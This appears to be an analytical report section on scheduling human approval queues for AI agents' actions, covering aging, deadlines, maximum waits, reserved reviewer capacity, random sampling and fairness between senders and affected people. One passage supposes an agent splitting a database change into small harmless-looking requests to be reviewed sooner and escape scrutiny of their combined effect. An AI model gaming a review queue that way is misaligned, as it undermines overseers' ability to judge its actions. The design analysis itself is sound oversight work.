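Oz, Shneer and Ziedins (2020) proved in *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads* that, for any fixed set of rates at which classes gain priority, every class's average wait grows without limit as the load approaches 1. In this limit, the waits are inversely proportional to the rates. Under strict priority, only the lowest class's average wait grows without limit.

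In overload, aging spreads the delay over all classes. At 21 quick requests an hour, a quick request that arrives at the end of the third eight-hour day waits about 1.7 working hours and a long one about 3.7. Under strict priority, the waits are 12 minutes and about eight hours. Long requests can still starve under aging, but only at extreme loads, above 60 quick requests an hour. The oldest quick request then gains priority faster than the oldest long one and always stays ahead.

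Oz and colleagues recommend aging when the load is well below 1. For heavier loads, they propose aging among the upper classes and giving those classes strict priority over the lowest one. In their simulation, the load jumped from 0.7 to 0.999 and the queues in all three classes grew. After a switch to strict priority, only the lowest class still had a long queue. They admit that it may be hard to tell over a short period whether the load is just below or just above 1.

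This makes sense for hospitals that can identify their most urgent patients, but it is riskier for an approval queue, where software may have put dangerous requests in the lowest class. Aging doesn't help these missed requests much either. Suppose recognised long requests go first and the software misses one in ten. If routine requests gain priority at half the rate of recognised ones, the average wait for missed requests falls only from 70 minutes to 55, while the wait for recognised ones rises from 7 minutes to 30.

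Waits may also stop growing because people go elsewhere. Oz and colleagues note that affordable private treatment can relieve a public hospital in this way. Users who turn off approval prompts have the same effect on an approval queue.

### Rules that set the aging rate

Highest response ratio next is a form of aging that needs no choice of rates. The reviewer takes the request with the highest value of

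(time waited + review time) ÷ review time

A two-minute request that has waited 10 minutes scores 6, as does a 20-minute request that has waited 100. Long requests therefore gain priority at a tenth of the rate of quick ones. Long requests wait 82 minutes on average, and quick ones wait 16. The score depends only on length and waiting time, so a dangerous request that takes long to review gains priority slowly.

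The generalised c-mu rule also accounts for harm. It ranks requests by the harm that one more minute's delay would do, divided by the review time. If total harm grows with the square of the wait, the harm from one more minute grows in proportion to the wait, and the rule becomes Kleinrock's aging. If delay is also equally harmful in both classes, the rule gives the same order as highest response ratio next.

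Kleinrock and Finkelstein derived the best aging rates for a similar cost measure, based on powers of each class's average wait. If the averages are squared and delay to long requests counts 5.5 times as much as delay to quick ones, it is best in the example to age long requests at half the rate of quick ones. The total cost is then 8 percent lower than when requests are handled in order of arrival, and 27 percent lower than when quick requests always go first. With the same weighting, strict priority would be best at any load below 0.45. Kleinrock and Finkelstein did not prove that aging is better than every other rule.

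The generalised c-mu rule prevents starvation only if the harm from each extra minute of waiting keeps rising. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) points out that this condition fails in content moderation, where the harm depends on how many people view a post. Leaving a post waiting does little further harm once nearly everyone has seen it. The paper proposes a different index for such cases. In an approval queue, delaying a request to revoke a stolen password also adds less harm once the thief has copied every file, so a rule that minimises only further harm could leave the request waiting.

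Content moderation already uses priority queues that rank posts by predicted views, predicted severity and review time, according to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024). The ranking resembles a c-mu index, but it includes aging only if a post's score also rises as it waits.

Giving each request a fixed score can't always produce the best order. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) proves this for agents that can either search for an answer or ask a person with limited time. In its example, the person should answer task A before task B when they are the only tasks, but B before A when a third task is added. No fixed scores for A and B can produce both orders. The order probably changes because the agent has a 75 percent chance of solving A by searching but only a 10 percent chance of solving B, so it makes sense to let the agent try A first when more tasks need the person.

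### Deadlines

Under earliest deadline first, every request gets a deadline on arrival, and the reviewer takes the one with the earliest deadline. For a fixed set of waiting requests, this order makes the longest delay past any deadline as short as possible. Suppose a request with a later deadline comes directly before one with an earlier deadline. Swapping them can't increase the worst delay, because the request with the later deadline now finishes when the other one used to, and it has more time before its deadline.

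Fixed deadlines also prevent starvation, because newer requests eventually have later deadlines than the one waiting. If quick requests are due two hours after they arrive and long ones three, a quick request can overtake a long one only if it arrives less than an hour later. At the original load, these quick requests add at most 30 minutes to the long requests' average wait, bringing it to no more than 75 minutes. Quick requests wait at least 21 minutes on average.

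Some deadlines can be based on how long an action can be undone, such as the 24 hours for which a company keeps deleted files. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) lists other ways to recover, such as cancelling a transaction or retracting a message, and recommends describing what happens to a command's consequences as well as to the command itself. For example, restoring a file on one computer does not withdraw a release that customers have already installed. The deadline should therefore reflect how long someone can still undo the consequences.

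*Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agent actions into five classes by how people or software could recover from them, and its default gate requires approval for three of the classes. To set deadlines from these classes, a scheduler would also need to know how long each recovery remains possible. The paper notes that an action can cause serious harm even if someone later compensates for it, so deadlines based on reversibility don't account for severity.

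Actions that haven't run yet have no reversibility window. If the team doesn't set a deadline for a request to run one, that request waits behind every request that has a deadline and can starve. Every request therefore needs a deadline, even an arbitrary one. Requesters who set their own deadlines have the same reason to exaggerate as those who set their own priority.

When the reviewer is overloaded, earliest deadline first can miss almost every deadline. Suppose three 20-minute requests are waiting, due in 15, 35 and 55 minutes. The reviewer takes them in that order and finishes each one five minutes late. Skipping the first, which nobody could have finished in time, would let the reviewer meet the other two deadlines.

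The same happens on a larger scale when every request must start within four hours and the load is 1.1. Under the rule, the reviewer then takes requests in order of arrival, and after about five working days nearly every request starts late. If the team turned away slightly more than a tenth of the work on arrival, the reviewer could start nearly all the rest in time. To choose what to turn away, the team needs a measure of importance, which a deadline does not provide.

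### A maximum wait

A team can add a maximum wait to any scheduling rule. *Multi-Layer Scheduling for MoE-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short algorithm for servers that run language models:

1. Calculate how long each request has waited.
2. Give high priority to any request past the limit, whatever its size.
3. Rank the others from shortest to longest.

If quick requests go first and the load stays at its original level, a four-hour limit would move fewer than one long request a day to the front, delaying quick requests only slightly. Tests on language-model servers in *Ranking Before Serving* (2025) showed a similar trade-off. Preventing starvation slightly raised the average delay but significantly reduced the 90th percentile, the delay that only the slowest tenth of requests exceed. In the radiology simulation, too, the average wait rose slightly and the longest wait fell.

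A request that reaches the maximum wait moves up the queue, but it may not be handled immediately. *Clairvoyant* (2026) uses a limit of about six seconds on a language-model server and claims that this guarantees an upper bound on the delay. But requests past the limit can still delay each other. If ten long requests pass the limit together in an approval queue, the last one waits at least three more hours.

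When many requests pass the limit, the rule turns into first come, first served. Suppose quick requests go first, the limit is two hours and the load is 1.1. After about one working day, long requests begin to reach the limit and move ahead of the quick ones. This leaves the reviewer 36 minutes an hour for quick requests, which need 42, so their waits grow too. Near the end of the third day, those waits also reach two hours. From then on, every request passes the limit before its turn, and the reviewer takes the oldest first.

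*Quota-Based Aging for Prediction-Guided Scheduling in LLM Serving* (2026) warns that promoting every overdue long request can overcorrect under heavy congestion, because these requests repeatedly take the places meant for short ones. The alternative named in its title is a quota. In an approval queue, a team could let one overdue long request move ahead each hour, which would take 20 minutes of the reviewer's time. If more than one became overdue in an hour, the others would wait, so the quota would limit the delay to quick requests but would no longer guarantee a maximum wait.

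### Reserved capacity

In the example, long requests need 40 percent of the reviewer's time. If the team reserves 45 percent for them, the backlog of long requests stays stable however many quick ones arrive. The remaining 55 percent guarantees time for up to 16.5 quick requests an hour, however many long ones arrive.

Reviewers can keep to these shares without interrupting a review. After a long review that takes 20 minutes, the reviewer spends at least 24 minutes on quick requests before starting another long one. If no quick requests are waiting, the next long review can start at once.

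The share has to be well above the load. The table shows average waits for long requests when quick ones arrive so often that the reviewer never runs out of them.

| Share reserved for long requests | Average wait for long requests |
|---|---|
| 40 percent | No limit |
| 42 percent | 7.9 hours |
| 45 percent | 3.0 hours |
| 50 percent | 80 minutes |
| 60 percent | 33 minutes |

A larger reserve lets long requests start sooner without reducing the number of quick requests the reviewer can finish. In the last four rows, long requests use 24 minutes an hour on average, which leaves time for 18 quick ones.

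When the reviewer is overloaded, only quick requests go undecided. At 21 quick requests an hour, the reviewer still finishes all the long ones, but about 24 quick ones are left at the end of each eight-hour day. Someone who floods the queue with harmless quick requests can therefore no longer starve long requests, but can still delay other quick ones.

Weighted fair queueing, developed for computer networks, applies the same idea to any number of classes. The software keeps a counter for each class and, after each review, adds the review time divided by the class's share. The reviewer then takes a request from the waiting class with the lowest counter. A 20-minute review in the long class adds 20 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 44 to that class's counter, and about 12 quick reviews raise the other counter by the same amount. The software needs only the actual time of finished reviews, so poor predictions do no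 damage. A class that has been empty should not keep its old low counter, or its requests could take all of the reviewer's time when they return.

*Justitia* (2025) tested a scheduler of the same name for AI agents' computing jobs. In the test, one large job competed with small jobs that arrived every second. When the server always chose the job with the least work left, the large job's delay grew with the number of small jobs. With the Justitia scheduler, the delay stayed bounded however many small jobs competed. The counting argument applies equally to human reviewers if they follow the order and record their time accurately.

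Missed cases get no benefit from the time reserved for long requests, because they compete in the routine class.

### Random selection

Lottery scheduling gives tickets to requests or classes of requests and draws one at random to choose which goes next. Every request with a ticket has some chance at every draw, so none is certain to wait forever. But there is no upper limit on how long a request can wait, and its chance at each draw shrinks as more requests join.

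Occasional random picks are enough to end starvation, as in Barabási's model. If the reviewer picks at random one time in twenty, the long request that the two agents starved has a 1 in 40 chance of being chosen at each pick and waits about 80 minutes on average.

If each draw selects a class, the split of tickets has to account for review times. Long requests take ten times as long to review as short ones, so giving them 45 percent of the tickets would give them 89 percent of the reviewer's time while both classes had requests waiting. To get 45 percent of the time, they should win only about 7.6 percent of the draws.

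A random sample from the low class also reveals missed cases, because selection does not depend on the label, the predicted length or anything else that put a request there. The share of missed cases in the sample shows how common they are in the whole class. In the example where the software misses one long request in ten, they make up about 0.8 percent of routine requests.

The software should draw the sample as requests arrive, because a sample of the waiting line contains too many requests that wait a long time. If it sends one in ten routine requests for prompt review, the reviewer sees about 12 a day and finds a missed case about every ten working days. A 95 percent chance of finding at least one takes about 380 sampled requests, or six weeks. Sampling therefore gives a slow warning and protects only the requests in the sample.

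### Protection below and above a load of 1

| Rule | Load below 1 | Load above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | Average waits are finite if arrivals are random | Upper classes can keep short waits while lower ones starve |
| Aging | Every request gets its turn | Waits grow in all classes, except at extreme loads |
| Earliest deadline first | Every request gets its turn | Most requests can miss their deadlines |
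| Maximum wait | Every request gets its turn | The queue reverts to order of arrival |
| Reserved capacity | Each class keeps its share | A class has a stable wait if its load is below its share |
| Lottery by class | Each class keeps its share on average | A class has a stable wait if its load is below its average share |

A combination of these rules probably works best for an approval queue. A very small class of urgent protective actions can go first while barely delaying the others. Reserved shares of reviewers' time can protect the remaining classes from each other. Requests within each class can go in order of arrival, and reviewers can check a random sample for wrong labels. A maximum wait is then most useful as an alarm that a class's share is too small.

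In overload, the choice of shares also determines which class bears the shortage.

### What to monitor

Three measures show whether a class is starving, provided the team calculates them separately for each class:

- Age of the oldest request: with quick requests first at 21 an hour, the oldest long request gets about 15 minutes older every hour, while quick ones wait only 12 minutes on average. The clock should start at the first submission, so that resubmitted requests don't appear new.
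- Share timed out: with a four-hour timeout at the same load, a quarter of long requests expire, but only 1.4 percent of all requests do.
- Load: this can show that a class is close to exceeding its share before long waits appear.

AWS recommends logging the time of each decision and who made it. A team that also logs when each request arrived and when its review began can separate waiting time from review time.

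These measures don't show whether reviewers are paying attention. Reid and colleagues also suggest tracking approvals per hour, the time a reviewer spends on each request, how often requests go to someone else, how often reviewers overrule the system, and how many planted errors they find.

They also propose capacity thresholds, the most review work one reviewer can sustain at each risk level in a given period. When the work exceeds a threshold, the organisation should slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Slowing the system reduces the load only if agents then send fewer requests; otherwise, the wait moves elsewhere.

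A threshold also affects how the software should choose requests for review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that how readily a classifier flags an action should depend partly on how much time reviewers have. It reports a 2025 result in which sending only selected cases to people caught about 15 percent more of the real problems than reviewing everything, with false alarms held at 1 percent.

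### Tests and proposals

Nobody appears to have published a trial of aging, earliest deadline first or reserved capacity in a human approval queue for AI agents. Reid and colleagues recommend capacity thresholds, sorting by risk and monitoring the queue's age, but report no trial of them. AWS describes approval workflows without timeouts or a fallback as a common mistake, but this is design advice, not an experiment.

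The evidence comes from related queues. Researchers have tested maximum waits and other protections against starvation on language-model servers, where software controls the order and the server doesn't tire. The radiology test of a maximum wait was a simulation. Oz and colleagues cite observations that an emergency department patient's chance of being seen rises faster as the wait approaches its target, so doctors there may already practise a kind of aging.

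Facebook has used deadlines in human review. *QUEST* (2021) describes a simulation of Facebook's content moderation queues that includes an upper limit on how long the system may take to review a job. Moderating content is more like approving an agent's actions than running a language-model server is, but a limit in the design is not evidence that reviewers met it or that it prevented harm.

Reid and colleagues suggest a test that could help fill this gap. An organisation plants known errors among the requests and compares how many of them reviewers find at their normal workload with how many they find when they have enough time. Running the test under two scheduling rules and recording how long each planted request waited would show whether a rule that shortens the longest waits also leads reviewers to miss more errors.

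## Fairness between requests, teams and affected people

A scheduling rule can distribute waiting time unfairly even when every request is eventually reviewed. Whether it does so depends on who is owed fairness: the request, the team or agent that sent it, or the person the action affects.

Suppose the reviewer becomes free and finds twelve requests waiting. A database team sent the first, which takes 20 minutes to review. A marketing agent then sent ten that take two minutes each. A support agent sent the last, a request to revoke a customer's stolen password, which also takes two minutes to review.

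| Basis of the order | Order of review | Further wait for the password request |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Database, marketing, password | 40 minutes |
| Length | Marketing, password, database | 20 minutes |
| Senders take turns | Database, one marketing request, password, other marketing requests | 22 minutes |
| Harm to the people affected | Password first | None |

Reviewing requests in order of arrival treats all twelve alike, and taking turns between senders treats all three alike. Neither method protects the customer, who sent nothing to the queue and probably doesn't know it exists.

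Researchers haven't settled on one measure of fairness in queues. Raz, Levy and Avi-Itzhak (2004), in *A resource-allocation queueing fairness measure*, noted that no commonly agreed measure existed, and *Fairness and classifications* (2007) calls fairness "an amorphous concept". Most proposals compare requests with each other. Wierman (2007), in *Scheduling for Today's Computer Systems*, groups them into proportional measures (based on length), temporal measures (based on order of arrival) and hybrids of the two.

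### Order of arrival and the spread of waits

One simple measure is how often a later request overtakes an earlier one. The count is zero under first come, first served. If quick requests go first in the running example, 22.5 later requests overtake the average long one. If long requests go first, only 1.5 later requests overtake the average quick one, but there are far more quick requests. The totals are 27 and 22.5 overtakings an hour, so the total is similar for two rules that treat the classes in opposite ways.

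Queueing theorists have traditionally used the variance of waiting times instead. In the example, the standard deviation across all requests is 51 minutes when they are handled in order of arrival, 36 when quick requests go first and 92 when long requests go first. By this measure, putting quick requests first is the fairest of the three, even though later requests overtake earlier ones.

Raz, Avi-Itzhak and Levy, in *Locality of reference and the use of Sojourn time variance*, criticize this measure for comparing requests from different busy periods, which are stretches when the reviewer works without a break. A request sent on a quiet Monday waits less than one sent on a hectic Tuesday, which raises the variance even though neither request affected the other. Such differences in congestion account for all of the 51 minutes under first come, first served.

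### Slowdown

Slowdown is the total time a request spends in the system divided by its review time. A request that waits 45 minutes for a two-minute review has a slowdown of 47 ÷ 2 = 23.5.

| Rule | Quick requests | Long requests |
|---|---|---|
| In order of arrival | 23.5 | 3.25 |
| Quick requests first | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Long (riskier) requests first | 38.5 | 1.4 |
| Equal sharing | 10 | 10 |

The usual benchmark is the slowdown every request would have under equal sharing, which is 1 ÷ (1 − load), or 10 in the example. *Classifying scheduling policies with respect to unfairness in an M/GI/1* (Wierman and Harchol-Balter, 2003) sorts large classes of scheduling rules into three types of unfairness, based on whether a rule keeps jobs of every length within the benchmark always, only under some conditions, or never.

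If waits should be proportional to review time, first come, first served is unfair to quick requests because it gives every request the same wait in minutes. A 45-minute wait is 22.5 times as long as a two-minute review but only 2.25 times as long as a 20-minute one.

Reviewing the shortest requests first is fair when measured by slowdown (waiting time relative to review time), although people fear it will starve long requests. Long requests wait ten times as long as quick ones, but they also take ten times as long to review, so the slowdowns are equal.

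Passing is weak evidence against starvation, because the benchmark rises with congestion. At 17 quick requests an hour, long ones wait 5.3 hours and have a slowdown of 17, but they still pass because the benchmark is now 30. As the load approaches 1, the benchmark grows without limit, so almost any wait would pass.

The mix of requests also matters. Suppose 28.5 quick requests arrive every hour and one long request arrives every 20 hours, which gives the same load as before. If reviewers handle quick requests first, the long ones wait about 11 hours and their slowdown is 34.5, so the rule now fails.

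Extremely long jobs do well on this measure. *Understanding the slowdown of large jobs in an M/GI/1 system* (2002) proves that, under every rule that keeps the server busy while work waits, a job's slowdown settles at or below the benchmark as its length grows towards infinity. In the example, a rare ten-hour audit that always went last would wait seven and a half hours on average. Its slowdown would be only 1.75, the second-lowest figure so far, because the wait is shorter than the audit itself.

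Measuring fairness by slowdown thus assumes that a longer job can fairly wait longer. This makes sense for someone downloading a large file, who expects a long wait. It is less convincing for approvals, where the length of a review doesn't indicate how long the requester, or anyone the action affects, can wait without harm.

Ranking by length also rewards senders who split their requests. *Minimizing the worst slowdown* connects slowdown with incentive compatibility, which means nobody gains by gaming the rule. Suppose an agent splits one 20-minute database change into ten two-minute pieces. If the reviewer takes quick requests first, they would finish all ten after 29 minutes on average, compared with 110 for the whole change. The reviewer would also see ten small steps that look harmless and might never consider their combined effect.

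### Credit for waiting and for length

Raz, Levy and Avi-Itzhak's measure gives requests credit both for having arrived early and for being short. If N requests are present, each deserves 1/N of the reviewer's time at that moment. A request's discrimination is the time it received minus the time it deserved:

D = s − ∫ (1 ÷ N(t)) dt

Here s is the review time, and the integral runs from the request's arrival to its departure. A positive D means the request got more than its share. The values of D sum to zero over a busy period, so the measure of a rule's unfairness is how widely they vary.

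Suppose a request that takes 20 minutes to review arrives together with two quick ones. If the reviewer handles the long one first, all three are in the queue for those 20 minutes. The long request's fair share of the reviewer's time is a third, or 6.7 minutes, but it gets all 20.

| Order | Long request | First quick request | Second quick request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long first | +13.3 | −5.7 | −7.7 |
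| Quick first | −1.7 | +1.3 | +0.3 |

Reviewing the quick request first is much fairer here, but reviewing a long request first becomes fairer once it has waited long enough. Suppose a long request arrives just as the reviewer opens another request, and a quick one arrives just as that review ends. The values of D vary less when the quick request goes first, unless the long one has waited more than 18 minutes, in which case they vary less when the long one goes first. In this simple case, the threshold is the difference between the two review times, 20 − 2 minutes.

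This is a reasonable compromise between order of arrival and length, but like both of them it takes no account of harm.

### Fair shares between senders

Rules that treat requests equally give the most time to whoever sends the most requests. Suppose the 15 quick requests an hour come from five agents that send three each, and the database team sends the long ones. If one agent gets stuck in a loop and sends 30 quick requests an hour instead of three, demand for review rises from 54 minutes an hour to 108.

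Max-min fairness makes the smallest share of the reviewer's time as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. No sender gets more time than it needs, and senders that need more share whatever time the lighter users leave unused. The table shows minutes of review per hour.

| Sender | Needs | In order of arrival | Max-min, equal weights | Max-min, double weight for database team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
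| Each of four normal agents | 6 | 3.3 | 6 | 6 |
| Database team | 24 | 13.3 | 18 | 24 |
| Looping agent | 60 | 33.3 | 18 | 12 |

If requests are reviewed in order of arrival, the looping agent takes more than half of the reviewer's time, and the four normal agents get just over half of the review time they need. Max-min sharing gives those four all the time they need.

Equal weights don't give the database team enough review time, though, because its requests take longer. Doubling its weight solves this, and so does taking one request from each sender in turn, since a turn lasts as long as the review does. According to slides from a University of Washington operating systems course, taking turns and max-min fairness both avoid starvation. But taking turns by request rewards a sender for bundling many actions into one long request.

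Computer networks have the same problem. According to Simon Fraser University's *Weighted fair queuing history*, first come, first served works well only when there is no congestion, because a heavy stream can starve light ones by keeping the queue full. An approval queue with no maximum length would not starve anyone in this way, but every sender's wait would grow. If the queue had a maximum length, the looping agent would take most of the places.

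Sender fairness also depends on who counts as a sender. If the looping agent worked through ten sub-agents and each got an equal share, together they would get 40 minutes an hour and the database team would get only four. An organisation can prevent this by giving shares to accountable teams and making each team's agents divide its share.

Dividing review time fairly between senders can still harm the people their actions affect. Suppose the looping agent gets 12 minutes an hour, enough for six reviews, and after an hour discovers that a customer's password has been stolen. If the reviewer takes each sender's requests in order, the agent's request to revoke the password waits about four hours behind its own earlier requests. The customer suffers for the agent's mistake, so such requests should go into an urgent class that isn't limited by the senders' shares.

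Max-min shares keep light senders' waits stable in overload while the heavy sender's backlog grows. In work on overloaded systems with several classes of customer, Chan calls such an outcome unfair and proposes that the backlogs of all classes grow in set proportions. This seems too generous to an agent that caused the overload by malfunctioning, but it is more persuasive when demand rises for ordinary reasons. At 21 quick requests an hour, 48 minutes of work go undone each day. Dividing the shortage equally in minutes would leave 12 quick requests and 1.2 long ones unreviewed, instead of 2.4 long ones and no quick ones.

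### Dividing reviewers' hours at Meta

A company can also build fairness into its staffing plan before any request arrives. Allouah, Kroer and colleagues studied this at Meta in *Fair Allocation Over Time, with Applications to Content Moderation* (2023). Outside partners supply Meta with human reviewers for categories of content such as spam and hate speech. Each partner has limited hours, and its reviewers can handle only the categories they have the training and language skills for.

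Meta forecasts how many hours each category will need. The plan has to cover every forecast, and fairness concerns only the hours left over, which protect a category if more work arrives than expected. The main method chooses the plan that maximises the sum, over all categories, of

weight × log(hours assigned − hours forecast)

The logarithm makes an extra hour count for more in a category with few spare hours. If every partner could handle every category, equal weights would give each category the same number of spare hours, while weights equal to the forecasts would give each category spare hours equal to the same percentage of its forecast.

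Allouah and colleagues tested both versions on transformed data from one medium-sized market. With equal weights, every category but one received 60 hours more than its forecast. With weights equal to the forecasts, every category but that one received about 128 percent of its forecast. The exception was the only category that one of the partners could handle.

They also tried the leximin rule, which maximises the smallest weighted surplus, then the second smallest, and so on. They proved that with equal weights it gives the same result as the main method, provided each partner either can or can't handle a category. With weights equal to the forecasts, it gave much of the surplus to the category with the smallest forecast. They judged this a poor fit for the business.

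In the approval example, the reviewer has six spare minutes an hour to divide between the two classes. Equal weights give each class three of them, so quick requests get 33 minutes in total and long ones get 27. These are the 55 and 45 percent shares used in the earlier example of reserved capacity. Proportional weights give nearly the same split.

The choice of weights matters more for a new kind of request. Allouah and colleagues point out that a forecast of zero may mean only that the software has no history to learn from. Equal weights would give a third class with a forecast of zero two minutes an hour, while weights equal to the forecasts would give it nothing. Equal weights are safer for an approval queue, because often nobody understands a new kind of action well.

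Fairness can also be judged over each day or over a month. In *Temporal Fair Division*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah study when a plan can be fair over both periods. A team that reviewed long requests only on Fridays might give them a fair share of the week, but a request sent on a Monday would wait four days.

Allouah and colleagues offer a version for each aim. One adds up a category's spare hours over all periods, so a good period can make up for a bad one. The other takes the geometric mean, which multiplies the spare hours together, so a category with none in some period scores zero overall. They applied the second version to four periods and found that most assignments stayed fairly steady. A third version rewards steadiness directly, because partners find steady assignments easier to staff.

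The method assumes more reviewer hours than forecast work, so it doesn't cover lasting overload. It sets how many hours each category gets, but not which post a reviewer sees next. The results show how the plans divide hours, but not whether posts waited less or users were harmed less.

### How people judge queues

In *Perspectives on Queues*, Larson (1987) defines social injustice in a queue as a violation of first in, first out, and says it can infuriate customers. He adds that their attitudes also depend on the surroundings and on whether anyone tells them how long they will wait.

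A queue can seem unjust even when nobody gets worse treatment. Rafaeli, Barron and Haber (2002), in *The Effects of Queue Structure on Attitudes*, had 134 people wait in simulated queues on a computer screen. Some waited in a single line that fed all the servers, and others waited in one of several parallel lines and couldn't switch. People in parallel lines felt that the queue was less just, even when there were no objective inequalities, and found the wait less predictable.

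This favours one shared list for a team of reviewers over a separate list for each reviewer. A shared list also prevents a request from waiting for one busy reviewer while another is free.

Serving requests in order of arrival doesn't satisfy everyone either. Zhou and Soman (2008), in *Consumers' waiting in queues*, argue that people care about justice apart from order, since waits can differ even when nobody jumps the line. For example, someone who arrives just after a large group waits longer than average. In an approval queue, a team might feel unfairly treated if its request arrived just after a marketing agent's batch of fifty, and sender shares would address that complaint.

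The people in these studies wait for their own service and can often see who goes ahead of them. Zhou and Soman describe a queue as a social setting where people expect each other to follow shared rules. Teams that send approval requests usually can't see each other's requests, so they may notice a long wait without knowing that anyone overtook them.

Showing each team an expected wait would probably help, as Larson's work suggests. But if the tool showed nine minutes for quick requests and 90 for long ones, senders would also see how much they could gain by splitting their requests. Teams that consider a queue unfair might exaggerate urgency or turn off approval prompts, though none of these experiments tested that.

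### When unequal waits follow risk

Hospitals treat the sickest patients first, and few people consider this unfair. If patients had to choose a rule before knowing how ill they would be, they would probably all choose this one. Supporters of risk-based review can similarly argue that unequal waits are fair if they are based on risk.

This works only if the score measures the harm caused by delay, rather than the danger of the action. If a database change does no harm while it waits, putting long requests first makes every other sender wait half an hour longer with almost no benefit.

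The comparison with patients also holds only if anyone might need the priority one day. A marketing team that never sends long requests always waits longer because of the rule and never gets a faster review in return. Its customers would have a reason to accept this only if the rule protected them too.

A more serious objection is that errors in risk scores may mainly affect particular groups. Suppose half of the long requests affect customers who write in English and half affect customers who write in other languages. The software fails to recognise 5 percent of the first kind and 15 percent of the second as long, and the long requests it recognises go first. The average wait is then 10 minutes for requests that affect customers who write in English and 17 minutes for the others.

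Both groups still wait far less than the 45 minutes each would wait if requests were handled in order of arrival. Whether the gap is unfair depends on whether fairness means equal waits, which favors order of arrival, or the shortest possible wait for the worse-off group, which favors the sorting software. If the software still missed 5 percent of long requests in English, it would have to miss about 73 percent of the other long requests before that group waited longer than it would in order of arrival.

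The averages make this defence look stronger than it is. The missed requests wait 70 minutes, and three-quarters of them affect the second group. These waits also grow without limit when quick requests increase, so the group with more errors is more exposed to starvation.

Some evidence suggests that errors are uneven. The toxicity model in Lee and colleagues' simulation was far less accurate in its worst class than on average, and the classes depended partly on which group a comment mentioned. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of waiting times across affected groups in an approval queue for AI agents, so the size of the problem there is unknown.

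A company could look for such a gap in the random sample of routine requests described earlier. If the sample included one missed case every ten working days, it would contain about 25 missed cases after a year. With miss rates of 5 and 15 percent, about 6 of these would affect the first group and 19 the second. That is enough to suggest a difference but not to measure it well. The company would also have to record whom each action affects, but an agent's request may name only a file or an account number.
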